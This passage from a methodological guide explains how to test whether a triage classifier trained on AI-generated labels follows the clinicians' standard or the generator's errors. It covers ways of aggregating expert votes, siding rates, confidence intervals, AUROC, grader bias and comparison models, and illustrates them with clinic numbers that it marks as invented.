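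A more useful idea in the same study is to apply the calculation separately to one-step errors on the scale and to larger ones. One-step errors suggest a blurred boundary between neighbouring labels, while larger ones suggest that people understand the concept differently. Adding 200 labelled examples substantially improved the AI labels on a task where the students' errors were mostly one-step, but better prompting helped very little on a task where they were mostly larger. Xu and colleagues sensibly recommend adding examples when a boundary is blurred and rewriting the definition when people understand the concept differently, though their four datasets are too few to settle the matter.

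The clinic's two labels have no steps between them, so to see how far apart the experts are, it could ask the panel how soon each patient should be seen. Experts who answer "tonight" and "tomorrow morning" disagree about where to draw the line between the labels, but the disagreement is more fundamental if one says "tonight" and another says "no need".

### Missing information and genuine ambiguity in HealthBench

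Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no decisions that 186 physicians made for HealthBench. The decisions covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one chatbot response judged against one criterion. They found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the decisions (a measure of how much they differed) and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was at the level of the individual case.

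This 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in quality between responses, which physicians can agree on. For yes-or-no decisions, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree about it, so a disagreement rate of 22% gives a variance of 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this rough calculation, about 59 of the 81.8 points come from disagreement over the same case, and about 23 from differences between responses that physicians agree on.

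The 2.4% means few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians could still belong to different schools of practice, because two schools can be equally strict on average and differ on particular kinds of case.

Contested cases were also hard to predict. A model that used features such as response length had an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing, and models that used the full text did no better than guessing. The clinic can't count on filtering out contested messages before its clinicians read them.

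The kind of uncertainty in a conversation did make a clear difference. Physicians had marked some of the conversations for this in a separate exercise. *Reducible* uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and *irreducible* uncertainty comes from open medical questions.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement compared with no uncertainty (95% interval) |
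|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect, so the clinic has good reason to look for missing details first. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying them would leave most disagreements unresolved. In 94% of the cases, only two physicians gave judgments and neither judged the case twice, so the data can't distinguish careless errors from settled differences of opinion.

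The result for genuine ambiguity may not carry over to triage. HealthBench physicians judged how well a chatbot had responded, so they could agree that a response dealt sensibly with an open question even if they would have answered it differently. The clinic's clinicians have to choose an answer, so open questions may divide them more.

### A panel that could not choose

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) describes almost the same review as the clinic's, but on a much more subjective task. Cognitive distortions are biased patterns of thought, such as concluding from one failed interview that you will never get a job. The researchers had GPT-4 label messages that people had written to a therapist, and kept the labels that appeared in at least four of five runs. Three psychology experts, one of them a co-author, then reviewed 101 random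 messages on which GPT-4's labels differed from the existing human ones. They saw both sets of labels in random order, without knowing the source, and could choose either, both or neither, or agree partly with one.

The experts' choices split almost evenly between GPT-4's labels and the human ones. They also agreed poorly with one another:

| Experts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.16 |
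| 2 and 3 | 0.11 |
| All three (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.20 |

Much of the disagreement came from Expert 3, who rejected both labels on 45% of the messages, compared with 5% for Expert 1 and 9% for Expert 2. This seems to reflect a stricter standard rather than carelessness. The response options also lowered the agreement figures, because an ordinary kappa counts it as full disagreement when one expert chooses "agree" and another chooses "partly agree" for the same label. Missing information contributed too, since many of the messages described events and feelings without stating the writer's thoughts, and a therapist would have asked more questions before naming a distortion.

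Sharma and colleagues conclude that the review neither supports nor refutes either set of labels. A disagreement set like this one can't show whether a trained model follows the experts' standard, because the experts on the panel don't share one.

GPT-4, by contrast, was very consistent across runs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. Classifiers trained on its labels also scored higher than those trained on human labels, for example a weighted F1 of 0.838 against 0.768 at detecting whether a message contained any distortion. But each classifier was tested on the kind of label it had learned from, so the higher score shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict. They would also be easier to predict if GPT-4 made the same mistakes every time.

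### Five ways to count a vote

Suppose the clinic asks five clinicians about the message that mentions dizziness on new tablets. Clinicians A, B and C call it urgent, and D and E do not. The first clinician had marked it urgent, but the generator had marked it not urgent, and the trained model also classifies it as not urgent.

Under a majority vote, the message is labelled urgent because three of the five clinicians called it urgent. This label discards the size of the split, and it depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all clinicians would call the message urgent, another panel of five would reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time.

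If the clinic keeps only unanimous cases, it drops any message its experts disagree on. This rule discards every close case and many clear ones. If five clinicians are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time. The remaining cases are easier than the messages the clinic actually receives.

Suppose the panel discusses the case to reach a consensus. E realises that she missed the word "new" before "tablets" and changes her vote. D still disagrees but gives way to a senior colleague, and the panel records a unanimous "urgent". The final label doesn't show that E corrected a mistake or that D still disagrees, so the clinic should save the votes cast before the discussion.

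**Weighting by reliability.** A method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 gives more weight to experts who seem more reliable. It starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each expert departs from them. It then recalculates the labels with the new weights, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each label, but one rate per expert is enough to show the idea. Suppose that, over many messages, A, B and C turn out to be right 70% of the time and D and E 90%. If both labels were equally likely to begin with, the odds that this message is urgent are

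(0.7 / 0.3)³ × (0.1 / 0.9)² = 0.157,

a probability of 14%. The label becomes "not urgent", against the majority.

This method assumes that every case has one right answer and that experts err independently. If A, B and C had trained together and shared a habit, their agreement would raise their estimated reliability. Experts from a minority school would get low weights whether or not they were right, so the method would discard their view. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest taking quality scores from outside sources such as a qualification test, which avoids rating experts by how much they agree with each other.

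The clinic can record the **full distribution** of votes, which is 60% urgent and 40% not urgent. This keeps every vote, but it leaves no single answer to score against and counts any careless errors as considered opinions. Five votes also give a poor estimate of the split, since three out of five is compatible with anything from 15% to 95% of all clinicians calling the message urgent.

| Method | Label | The trained model's "not urgent" is |
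|---|---|---|
| Majority | Urgent | Wrong |
| Unanimous only | None | Not scored |
| Discussion | Urgent | Wrong |
| Weighted | Not urgent | Right |
| Full distribution | 60% urgent | The answer of two clinicians in five |

The same answer can be right, wrong or unscored, so this choice too has to come before anyone looks at the model's answers.

### Is there a right answer to find?

The first four methods treat disagreement as noise around a right answer. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), a study of a large programme for labelling search data, notes that where only one label can be correct, disagreement between annotators can indicate an error. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) argues on more practical grounds that the signal annotators share is what matters, because training or evaluating a model usually requires one target per case.

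Other researchers think the standard should include variation among experts. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that a single "correct" label hides whether a model is wrong or agrees with a minority of physicians. Calderon and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where the one person who recognises an insult often belongs to an underrepresented group and is outvoted by people who don't see it.

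In triage each side is partly right, because "urgent" combines a prediction with a decision about how much risk to accept. Whether the dizzy patient has a dangerous reaction to the tablets is a factual question that medical records may later settle. But two clinicians could both put the chance at 2% and still disagree about whether that justifies a call today, and records can't settle that disagreement. The clinic can separate the two by asking its panel for a probability of harm as well as a label. If the probabilities differ, the clinicians disagree about the patient, and more information may help. If only the labels differ, the clinic needs a policy on acceptable risk, because further review won't resolve the disagreement.

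The choice changes which model counts as good. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the panel's majority answer gets the highest possible score on their measure. Someone who values the variation would object that such a model never expresses the minority view. To address this, Omar and colleagues offer a second version of their test, which a model fails if it makes the panel's labels much more uniform than people do. They also suggest testing each group of annotators separately when the groups are known.

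When experts are pooled into a single panel, the panel's make-up determines which school's views set the standard. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the smaller of two schools rarely passed when the larger school dominated the pool. A clinic that recruits four clinicians from one school and one from another has, perhaps unknowingly, chosen the first school's views as its standard.

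### Comparing the model with a human expert

If clinicians disagree with one another, no clinician would score 100% against the panel, so it makes little sense to expect a model to. Calderon and colleagues use a fairer comparison. They leave out one expert at a time and measure how well that expert and the model each agree with the rest of the panel.

Suppose five clinicians and the trained model all label 200 of the disagreement cases, chosen at random:

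| Clinician left out (invented numbers) | Clinician's agreement with the other four | Model's agreement with the same four |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 73% |
| B | 80% | 74% |
| C | 79% | 74% |
| D | 77% | 74% |
| E | 62% | 75% |
| Average | 76% | 74% |

The model, at 74%, does worse than four of the five clinicians. Its score is well short of 100% but close to the clinicians' average of 76%, which is misleading because E pulls it down. The clinic should publish the whole table and find out whether E is careless or applies a stricter standard, as Expert 3 did in the study of cognitive distortions.

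The *alternative annotator test* uses this comparison to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. For each expert, it measures how often the model agrees with the rest of the panel at least as well as the expert does, and how often the expert agrees with them at least as well as the model does. The model beats the expert if its figure is significantly higher after adding an allowance for experts' higher cost, and it passes if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three experts and say that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. They set the allowance at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, so a model can pass while agreeing with the panel somewhat less than they do. Cost has no bearing on whose standard a model has learned, so the table is more informative for the clinic's purpose than the pass-or-fail result.

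The test requires the same experts to label many of the same cases, which may not be feasible in a busy clinic. The version by Omar and colleagues needs only three or more labels per case, which can come from anyone. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. On a set of photographs with known answers, this version passed 8 of the 9 model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

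Agreement between experts has to be measured on the same cases as the model's score, because experts agree much more on some material than on other material. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers from 11 chatbots. Agreement was low on only 5% to 7% of the cases for three of the chatbots, but on 28% or more for two others. *JHealthBench-L* compares AI graders with physicians on matching cases. On 52 English cases, the AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians (on a version of F1 that gives both labels equal weight), while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another. The AI graders were about 6 points below the physicians, a much smaller gap than the one between their scores and a perfect score.

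### Reporting the 40 contested cases

The clinic now asks five clinicians to vote on each of its 40 contested messages and to explain their votes. The earlier review had caught the obvious slips. Of the 40 messages, 21 lack an important detail, 9 depend on the meaning of "urgent", 6 divide the clinicians by school, and 4 have no single right answer. The clinic can repair the 30 messages in the first two groups for its next round of testing, but all 40 stay contested in the current round because the repaired versions are new cases.

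| Vote (invented numbers) | Messages | Majority for the first clinician's label | Majority for the generator label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| 4–1 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 18 |

A majority rule would add 22 messages to the upheld cases and 18 to the overturned ones, and most of their labels would be decided by one vote. The contested messages make up 14% of the disagreement set, so decisions about them could change the model's share of right answers by up to 14 percentage points. The clinic should therefore report upheld, overturned and contested cases separately and base its main conclusion on the first two.

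The human yardstick also doesn't work on the contested messages alone, because clinicians agree too little on them. Five clinicians form ten pairs, of which four agree in a 3–2 vote and six in a 4–1 vote. Over the 40 messages, two clinicians agree 47% of the time on average. If half of all the votes are "urgent", chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random can pass their test when agreement is below 0.1, and they recommend using it only when agreement is at least 0.2.

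The contested messages can still help show whose standard the model learned. The generator label received 96 of the panel's 200 votes (48%) and won the majority on 18 of the 40 messages (45%). A model that had learned the clinicians' standard should therefore give the generator label on a little under half of them. If the trained model gives it on 34 of the 40 (85%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 93%), it agrees with the generator far more often than the clinicians do, even though at least one clinician would defend each of its answers.

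## Scoring the model on the disagreement cases

The clinic runs its trained model on the disagreement set, with the settings it uses in daily work, and counts how often the model gives each label. The main score comes from the 170 upheld cases. It excludes the 70 overturned cases because a model following either standard would give the generator label there.

### Three rates

Alongside the two siding rates, the clinic reports a *neither rate*, the share of disagreement cases on which the model gives a third label, refuses, or gives an unusable answer. The three rates add up to 100%.

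It is tempting to drop the third group and report only how the rest divide, as the usual score for cue-conflict images does. Two very different models can then look the same:

| Invented numbers, 100 disagreement cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 45 | 9 |
| Generator label | 30 | 6 |
| Neither | 25 | 85 |
| Expert label, as a share of the cases where the model sides with someone | 60% | 60% |

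Model B has barely learned the task, and its 60% is based on 15 answers. The expert-siding rate alone isn't enough either. A model that sides with the experts in 36% of cases and with the AI labeller in the other 64% has adopted the labeller's answers, while one that sides with the experts in 36%, the labeller in 4% and neither in 60% mostly makes mistakes of its own.

The score has to include cases where the model gives no usable answer. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues counted every invalid output as an error and retried a request only when the connection failed. An evaluator who reruns the model until it gives a usable answer is testing a different system from the one in use.

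If a task has dozens of labels, the model may rank the expert label a close second. Kim and colleagues give a label full credit if the model ranks it first, half if second, a third if third, and so on. An evaluator can average these credits separately for the expert labels and the generator labels to see which the model tends to rank higher, including when neither is its top answer.

### The clinic's score and its interval

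The trained model gave the clinicians' label on 61 of the 170 upheld cases (36%) and the generator's label on the other 109. It gave a usable answer every time, so its "neither" rate is zero.

For *x* matches in *n* cases, the 95% Wilson interval is

[*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

Here the middle of the interval is (61 + 1.92) / 173.84 = 0.362, and it extends 1.96 × √(39.11 + 0.96) / 173.84 = 0.071 in each direction. The expert-siding rate is therefore between about 29% and 43%. The whole range is below 50%, so the model sides with the generator more often than with the clinicians. Determining whether training caused this requires a comparison model.

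The simpler formula from the planning stage gives almost the same range, but it is unreliable for small groups. If the model sided with the clinicians on none of the 15 cases about tone, the simple interval would run from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying certainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 20%. Anglin (2026) simulated both methods in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. With fewer than 50 cases and a rate near 0% or 100%, the simple 95% interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and in some simulations 60% of the time or less.

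Researchers disagree about which confidence interval to use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simple formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (averages of many independent cases follow a bell curve). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects that the formula fails with fewer than a few hundred cases, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Disagreement sets are usually that small, so the Wilson interval is the safer choice.

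### When several cases come from one source

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. If one patient wrote four of the messages in the same guarded style, the trained model will probably treat them alike, so they carry less information than four messages from four patients.

Anglin describes a standard correction, which divides the number of cases by the *design effect*,

1 + ρ(*B* − 1),

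where *B* is the average number of cases per source and ρ measures how alike the model's results are within a source, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the clinic has two upheld messages per patient and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1.3, the 170 cases are worth about 131 independent ones, and the interval widens slightly, to between 28% and 44%. Built cases can fare much worse. If a writer had made ten pairs from each medical story, the design effect would be 3.7, and the 133 built cases would be worth only 36.

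The effect of grouping varies just as widely in real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for questions sharing a passage, the standard error became three times as large on DROP but only 10% larger on another reading test. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, intervals that allowed for grouping were typically four times as wide as Wilson intervals.

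The clinic can also measure the uncertainty by *resampling by source*, a form of bootstrap. It draws patients at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps every case from each patient drawn. It then calculates the siding rate, repeats this 2,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Li and colleagues did this with benchmark questions, keeping all the answers to a question together.

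Resampling makes sense whenever several cases share a patient, a document or a template, but its intervals can be too narrow when there are few sources. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, its 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time. A Wilson interval with the design-effect correction and a further adjustment for the small number of people did better.

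### The threshold problem

In 140 of the 170 upheld cases, the clinicians label the message urgent and the generator does not. In the other 30, the labels are reversed. A model that labels every message urgent, regardless of content, therefore agrees with the clinicians in 82% of cases.

The remedy is to score each direction separately and average the two rates:

| Invented numbers | Clinicians say urgent, generator does not (140) | Generator says urgent, clinicians do not (30) | All 170 cases | Average of the two directions |
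|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "urgent" | 140 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 82% | 50% |
| Trained model | 48 (34%) | 13 (43%) | 36% | 39% |

The average shows that the first model has no preference, and it makes the trained model's behaviour clearer. On the disagreement cases, the trained model is more likely to label a message "urgent" when the clinicians think it can wait (57%) than when they consider it urgent (34%).

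Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this kind of average for choosing between AI judges. In one of their examples, two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contained one. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher ordinary accuracy (90% to 85%) because most responses contain no violation, but the first has the higher average of the two rates (81% to 75%).

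The average is less precise than the pooled rate. The trained model's average has a 95% interval of about 29% to 49%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 cases in the smaller group. Adding 30 cases to that group would narrow the interval from ±10 points to ±7, while adding 30 to the larger group would barely change it.

Both figures are worth reporting, because the pooled rate describes the model's behaviour on the mix of disagreements in the clinic's mail, and the average is better evidence of whose standard the model follows. With more than two labels, each combination of expert label and generator label is a separate direction. Five levels of urgency give 20 directions, so an evaluator will usually have to group them, for example by whether the expert's label is higher or lower than the generator's.

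### Graded scores and AUROC

Most classifiers produce a probability and turn it into a label by comparing it with a cut-off. Suppose the clinic lowers the cut-off for "urgent" from 0.5 to 0.2. The model might now side with the clinicians on 84 of the 140 cases and on 6 of the 30. Its pooled expert-siding rate rises from 36% to 53%, although only the cut-off has changed. The average of the two directions hardly changes, from 39% to 40%, but it also depends on the cut-off. A model whose probabilities all fall below the cut-off gets 50% regardless of how it ranks the messages.

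AUROC avoids the cut-off by using only that order. The clinic pairs every message that the clinicians call urgent with every message that they don't, and counts the pairs in which the first has the higher probability of "urgent". Ties get half credit, as in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026):

AUROC = (*W* + *T*/2) / (*n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub>),

where *W* is the number of pairs in the clinicians' order, *T* the number of ties, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> the numbers of messages in the two groups.

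As with the quirky models, a score of 1 means the model agrees fully with the experts, 0 means it agrees fully with the generator, and 0.5 means it agrees equally with both.

In a small invented example, a model gives three calm messages about serious problems probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 of being urgent, and gives two alarmed messages about minor problems 0.20 and 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.5, it calls all five "not urgent", so it seems to follow the generator on every serious message. But of the six pairs of one serious and one minor message, it ranks the serious one higher in five, as the clinicians would, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. This model has largely learned the clinicians' standard, but its cut-off is too high. If the clinic's own model had an AUROC of 0.37 on the 170 upheld cases, changing the cut-off would not fix it, because its ranking would be closer to the generator's.

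AUROC needs disagreements in both directions. Mallen and colleagues left the questions about book authors out of this analysis because all the disagreements there went the same way. AUROC also doesn't measure what happens to patients at the cut-off in use, so it can supplement the siding rates but not replace them.

If a model gives only a label, the clinic can run it several times on each message and use the share of "urgent" answers as the score. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across a test's questions, four runs per question halve the variance of the overall result compared with a single run, and further runs can bring the reduction to at most two-thirds. He advises against lowering the model's randomness setting instead, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

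### Ranked pairs and ordered scales

In some tasks, the model chooses the better of two things or the more urgent of two patients. It may favour whichever comes first, so the evaluator should show each pair in both orders. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts the result as a tie if the model picks a different winner when the order changes. On a disagreement pair, the evaluator should score such a tie as "neither".

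Suppose the model sees 100 disagreement pairs, each in both orders. It picks the experts' choice both times on 30 pairs and the generator's both times on 40, and its choice changes with the order on the other 30. If the evaluator had shown each pair in only one order, chosen at random, those 30 would have been counted as preferences and split about evenly, so the expected rates would have been about 45% for the experts and 55% for the generator.

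When the order within each pair is random, always choosing the first item scores no better than chance, so it can't inflate a model's score the way always answering "urgent" can. But a habit of choosing the longer answer can. If the experts prefer the longer answer in most of the disagreement pairs, that habit will look like good judgement, so the evaluator should score those pairs separately from the ones where the experts prefer the shorter answer.

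On an ordered scale, the model can land between the two labels. If the generator rates a referral 2 out of 5 for urgency, the expert rates it 5 and the trained model rates it 3, the model has sided with neither but is closer to the generator. Its position is

(*m* − *g*) / (*e* − *g*),

where *m*, *g* and *e* are the ratings from the model, the generator and the expert. The result is 0 at the generator's rating and 1 at the expert's, and here it is 1/3. Values below 0 or above 1 mean that the model went beyond one of them.

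The average position should be reported with the three rates, because models that behave differently can have the same average. A model that rates everything 3 will average about 0.5 if the disagreements are balanced in both directions, and so will a model that gives the expert's exact rating half the time and the generator's the other half. The formula also treats every step on the scale as equal, which is doubtful when one step separates "this week" from "today". When the expert and the generator differ by a single step, there is no rating between theirs, so these cases are best reported separately.

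### Free-text answers

If the clinic's model wrote replies instead of labels, it might answer the calm message about the swollen calf with "Keep an eye on it, and call us if it gets worse." Scoring that reply means deciding whether it treats the message as urgent. When there are thousands of replies, another AI model, known as a *grader*, usually makes that decision.

The grader should identify which position a reply takes, without judging its quality. The clinic writes down the two positions in advance, for example "the patient should be seen today" and "the patient can wait". The grader sees them in random order, without being told whose they are, and can also answer "both" or "neither". Li and colleagues found that graders do badly when they have nothing to compare an answer against. On 200 general responses with no reference text, three AI judges had an average confidence above 90% but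 matched human labels for made-up content only 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A grader may also share the generator's biases. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three large models judge which student's answers were better. For each pair of students, they calculated how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini with one of the students, the excess was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the models that wrote the training text, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no excess.

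The judges could not pick out their own students' answers when asked. Style seems to account for much of the bias, because rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini. The excess was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the large models had only chosen the better of two answers and had not written the training text. This is closer to the clinic's situation, where the generator supplied only labels. Those models are now old, but newer ones still favour their own answers, which is a closely related bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from physicians and ranked all eight answers to each. Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models did.

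Even with precise yes-or-no criteria, a model acting as judge can favour its own answers. Pombal and colleagues found that this bias shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points with such criteria. Criteria about emergency referrals, the clinic's main concern, were among the most vulnerable. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of the bias when two recent models graded with a detailed marking guide. One of them, 5.6 Luna, gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers an average of 0.886. The study tested only one model per family, so it can't rule out the bias in other models.

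The clinic should therefore choose a grader unrelated to its generator, or several from different companies. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families reduced the bias without removing it. Clinicians also need to classify a random sample of the replies, so that the clinic knows how often the grader errs in each direction. Let *a* be the share of expert-siding replies that the grader recognises, and *b* the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as expert-siding. If the grader reports an expert-siding rate of *y*, the corrected rate is

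(*y* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose the grader leans towards the generator, with *a* at 80% and *b* at 5%. A reported rate of 32% then corresponds to a true rate of 0.27 / 0.75 = 36%.

Overall agreement with people can hide whether a grader's errors are mostly lenient or strict. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, the grader gpt-oss-20b agreed with human annotators on 91% of 300 answers, slightly less often than two stronger models did. Yet it accepted a wrong or missing answer as correct only once, while the other graders did so 8 to 21 times. A grader's error rates can also differ between the trained models it grades, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the same correction to all of them when this happens. For example, a grader that favours the generator's style may misgrade replies from the generator's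 student more often than replies from an unrelated model.

### From the siding rate to an effect on all cases

A siding rate covers only the disagreements, so to find out how often the problem reaches a patient, the clinic multiplies it by the share of messages on which such disagreements occur. Upheld cases, where the generator was wrong and the clinicians were right, make up 8.5% of the double-labelled sample. The trained model gives the generator's label on 64% of them, so it repeats the generator's error on 8.5% × 64% ≈ 5.4% of all messages.

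Dividing 109 by 2,000 gives the same figure and the right interval, 4.5% to 6.5%. Multiplying the ends of the siding rate's interval by 8.5% would ignore the uncertainty in the 8.5% itself.

The two kinds of error have different consequences. Of the 109 errors, 92 are urgent messages that the model marks as not urgent, or 46 in every 1,000 messages. The other 17, about 8 in every 1,000, are messages that could have waited but that the model marks as urgent.

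After this multiplication, a model that copies its generator much less faithfully can turn out to do more damage. If 1% of labels are wrong and a model agrees with the generator on 90% of them, it repeats an error on 0.9% of cases. If 40% of labels are wrong and a model agrees with the generator on only 20% of them, it repeats an error on 8% of cases.

If the clinic searched for its disagreements, it has to apply the sampling weights and leave out the built cases before multiplying. The 34 contested cases where the model gives the generator label make up another 1.7% of all messages, but they should be reported on a separate line.

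### Results by type of disagreement

The clinic sorts its 170 upheld cases by the reason the reviewers gave for rejecting the generator label:

| Why the generator was wrong (invented numbers) | Cases | Trained model sides with the clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's tone misled it | 15 | 2 (13%) | 4% to 38% |
| It overlooked recent surgery or a medicine | 65 | 11 (17%) | 10% to 28% |
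| It misread a date, dose or number | 50 | 33 (66%) | 52% to 78% |
| No clear pattern | 40 | 15 (38%) | 24% to 53% |

The overall rate is 36%, but it varies widely by type of error. The model repeats most of the generator's errors about surgery and medicines but avoids two-thirds of the misread details, as one would expect if a model learns errors that follow a pattern and averages out scattered ones. Errors about surgery and medicines are also the first ones for the clinic to fix, since they account for 54 of the 109 repeated errors.

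An average can even hide effects that cancel out. Li and colleagues compared JEV with GPT-6 as judges of paired chat answers. JEV was 10 points more accurate than GPT-6 when the better answer was more elaborate, and 9 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the two judges would have had almost the same average accuracy, which would have hidden JEV's bias toward elaborate writing.

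The clinic should fix the categories before it sees the trained model's answers, so that it can't keep regrouping the messages until one group looks alarming. Even with fixed categories, some results will be flukes. If the clinic reports ten independent groups with 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate. A surprising result in a small group is a reason to build more cases of that kind, as the clinic did for tone.

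## Measuring what training changed

The clinic's trained model gives the generator's label on 109 of the 170 upheld cases. It may have learned those answers from the generator's labels, it may have given the same answers before the clinic trained it, or the cases may be so hard that most models get them wrong. To find out, the clinic runs comparison models on the same 170 cases.

### Other reasons to side with the generator

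Language models learn from much the same text, so two of them can make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. The simplest measure of this overlap is *error consistency*, which is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each model is right or wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases by chance. If the observed figure is 90%, the error consistency is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44, and half of each model's errors are on cases the other also gets wrong.

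In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on the harder questions.

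Before the clinic trained its model, the model gave the same label as the generator on 68 of the 170 upheld cases. If it was wrong on 15% of all messages and its errors were unrelated to the generator's, it would have matched the generator on about 26. (These numbers, like all the clinic's, are invented.) The extra overlap could come from tendencies the two models share or from messages that are hard for any model, but it can't come from the generator's labels, because the clinic's model hadn't yet been trained on them.

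Models with no training on the task can also differ in which of two sources they follow. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Sometimes a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, when given both, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the two companies' general training methods explain the gap, but they didn't test this. Each model also had its own set of conflicts, so part of the gap may come from differences between the cases. The clinic avoids that problem by giving every comparison model the same 170 messages.

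### The comparison models

| Model (invented results) | How it differs from the trained model | Sides with the clinicians | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | – | 61 (36%) | – |
| Before training | No training on this task | 102 (60%) | The model always gave these answers |
| Expert labels | Clinicians labelled the training messages | 136 (80%) | The cases are too hard for this model |
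| Another generator's labels | A different AI model labelled the training messages | 92 (54%) | Any AI labels would have had the same effect |
| New random seeds | Chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples | 57 to 66 (34% to 39%) | The result is a fluke of one training run |

**The model before training** is the easiest comparison to make, but it may not always give usable answers, as with Qwen3-8B in the shift-scheduling study. With a small classifier such as BERT, developers usually add a new output layer for the task, and the model's answers are arbitrary until they train that layer. In that case, the clinic has to rely on the other comparisons.

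The model may also have learned from the generator before the clinic trained it, since many developers train their models partly on text written by other companies' models. Instruction training often uses such text, so Li and colleagues, in their work on preference leakage, started from student models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. If the clinic's starting model had already learned from the generator, the comparison would understate the generator's total influence but still measure what the clinic's own training added.

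A before-and-after comparison can also mislead in the other direction. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied two models, T5 and OLMo, each trained to follow instructions on a different dataset. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to let existing beliefs sway one's judgement of an argument's logic. Both models scored close to zero before this training. Afterwards T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, so the two datasets would seem to have taught opposite habits.

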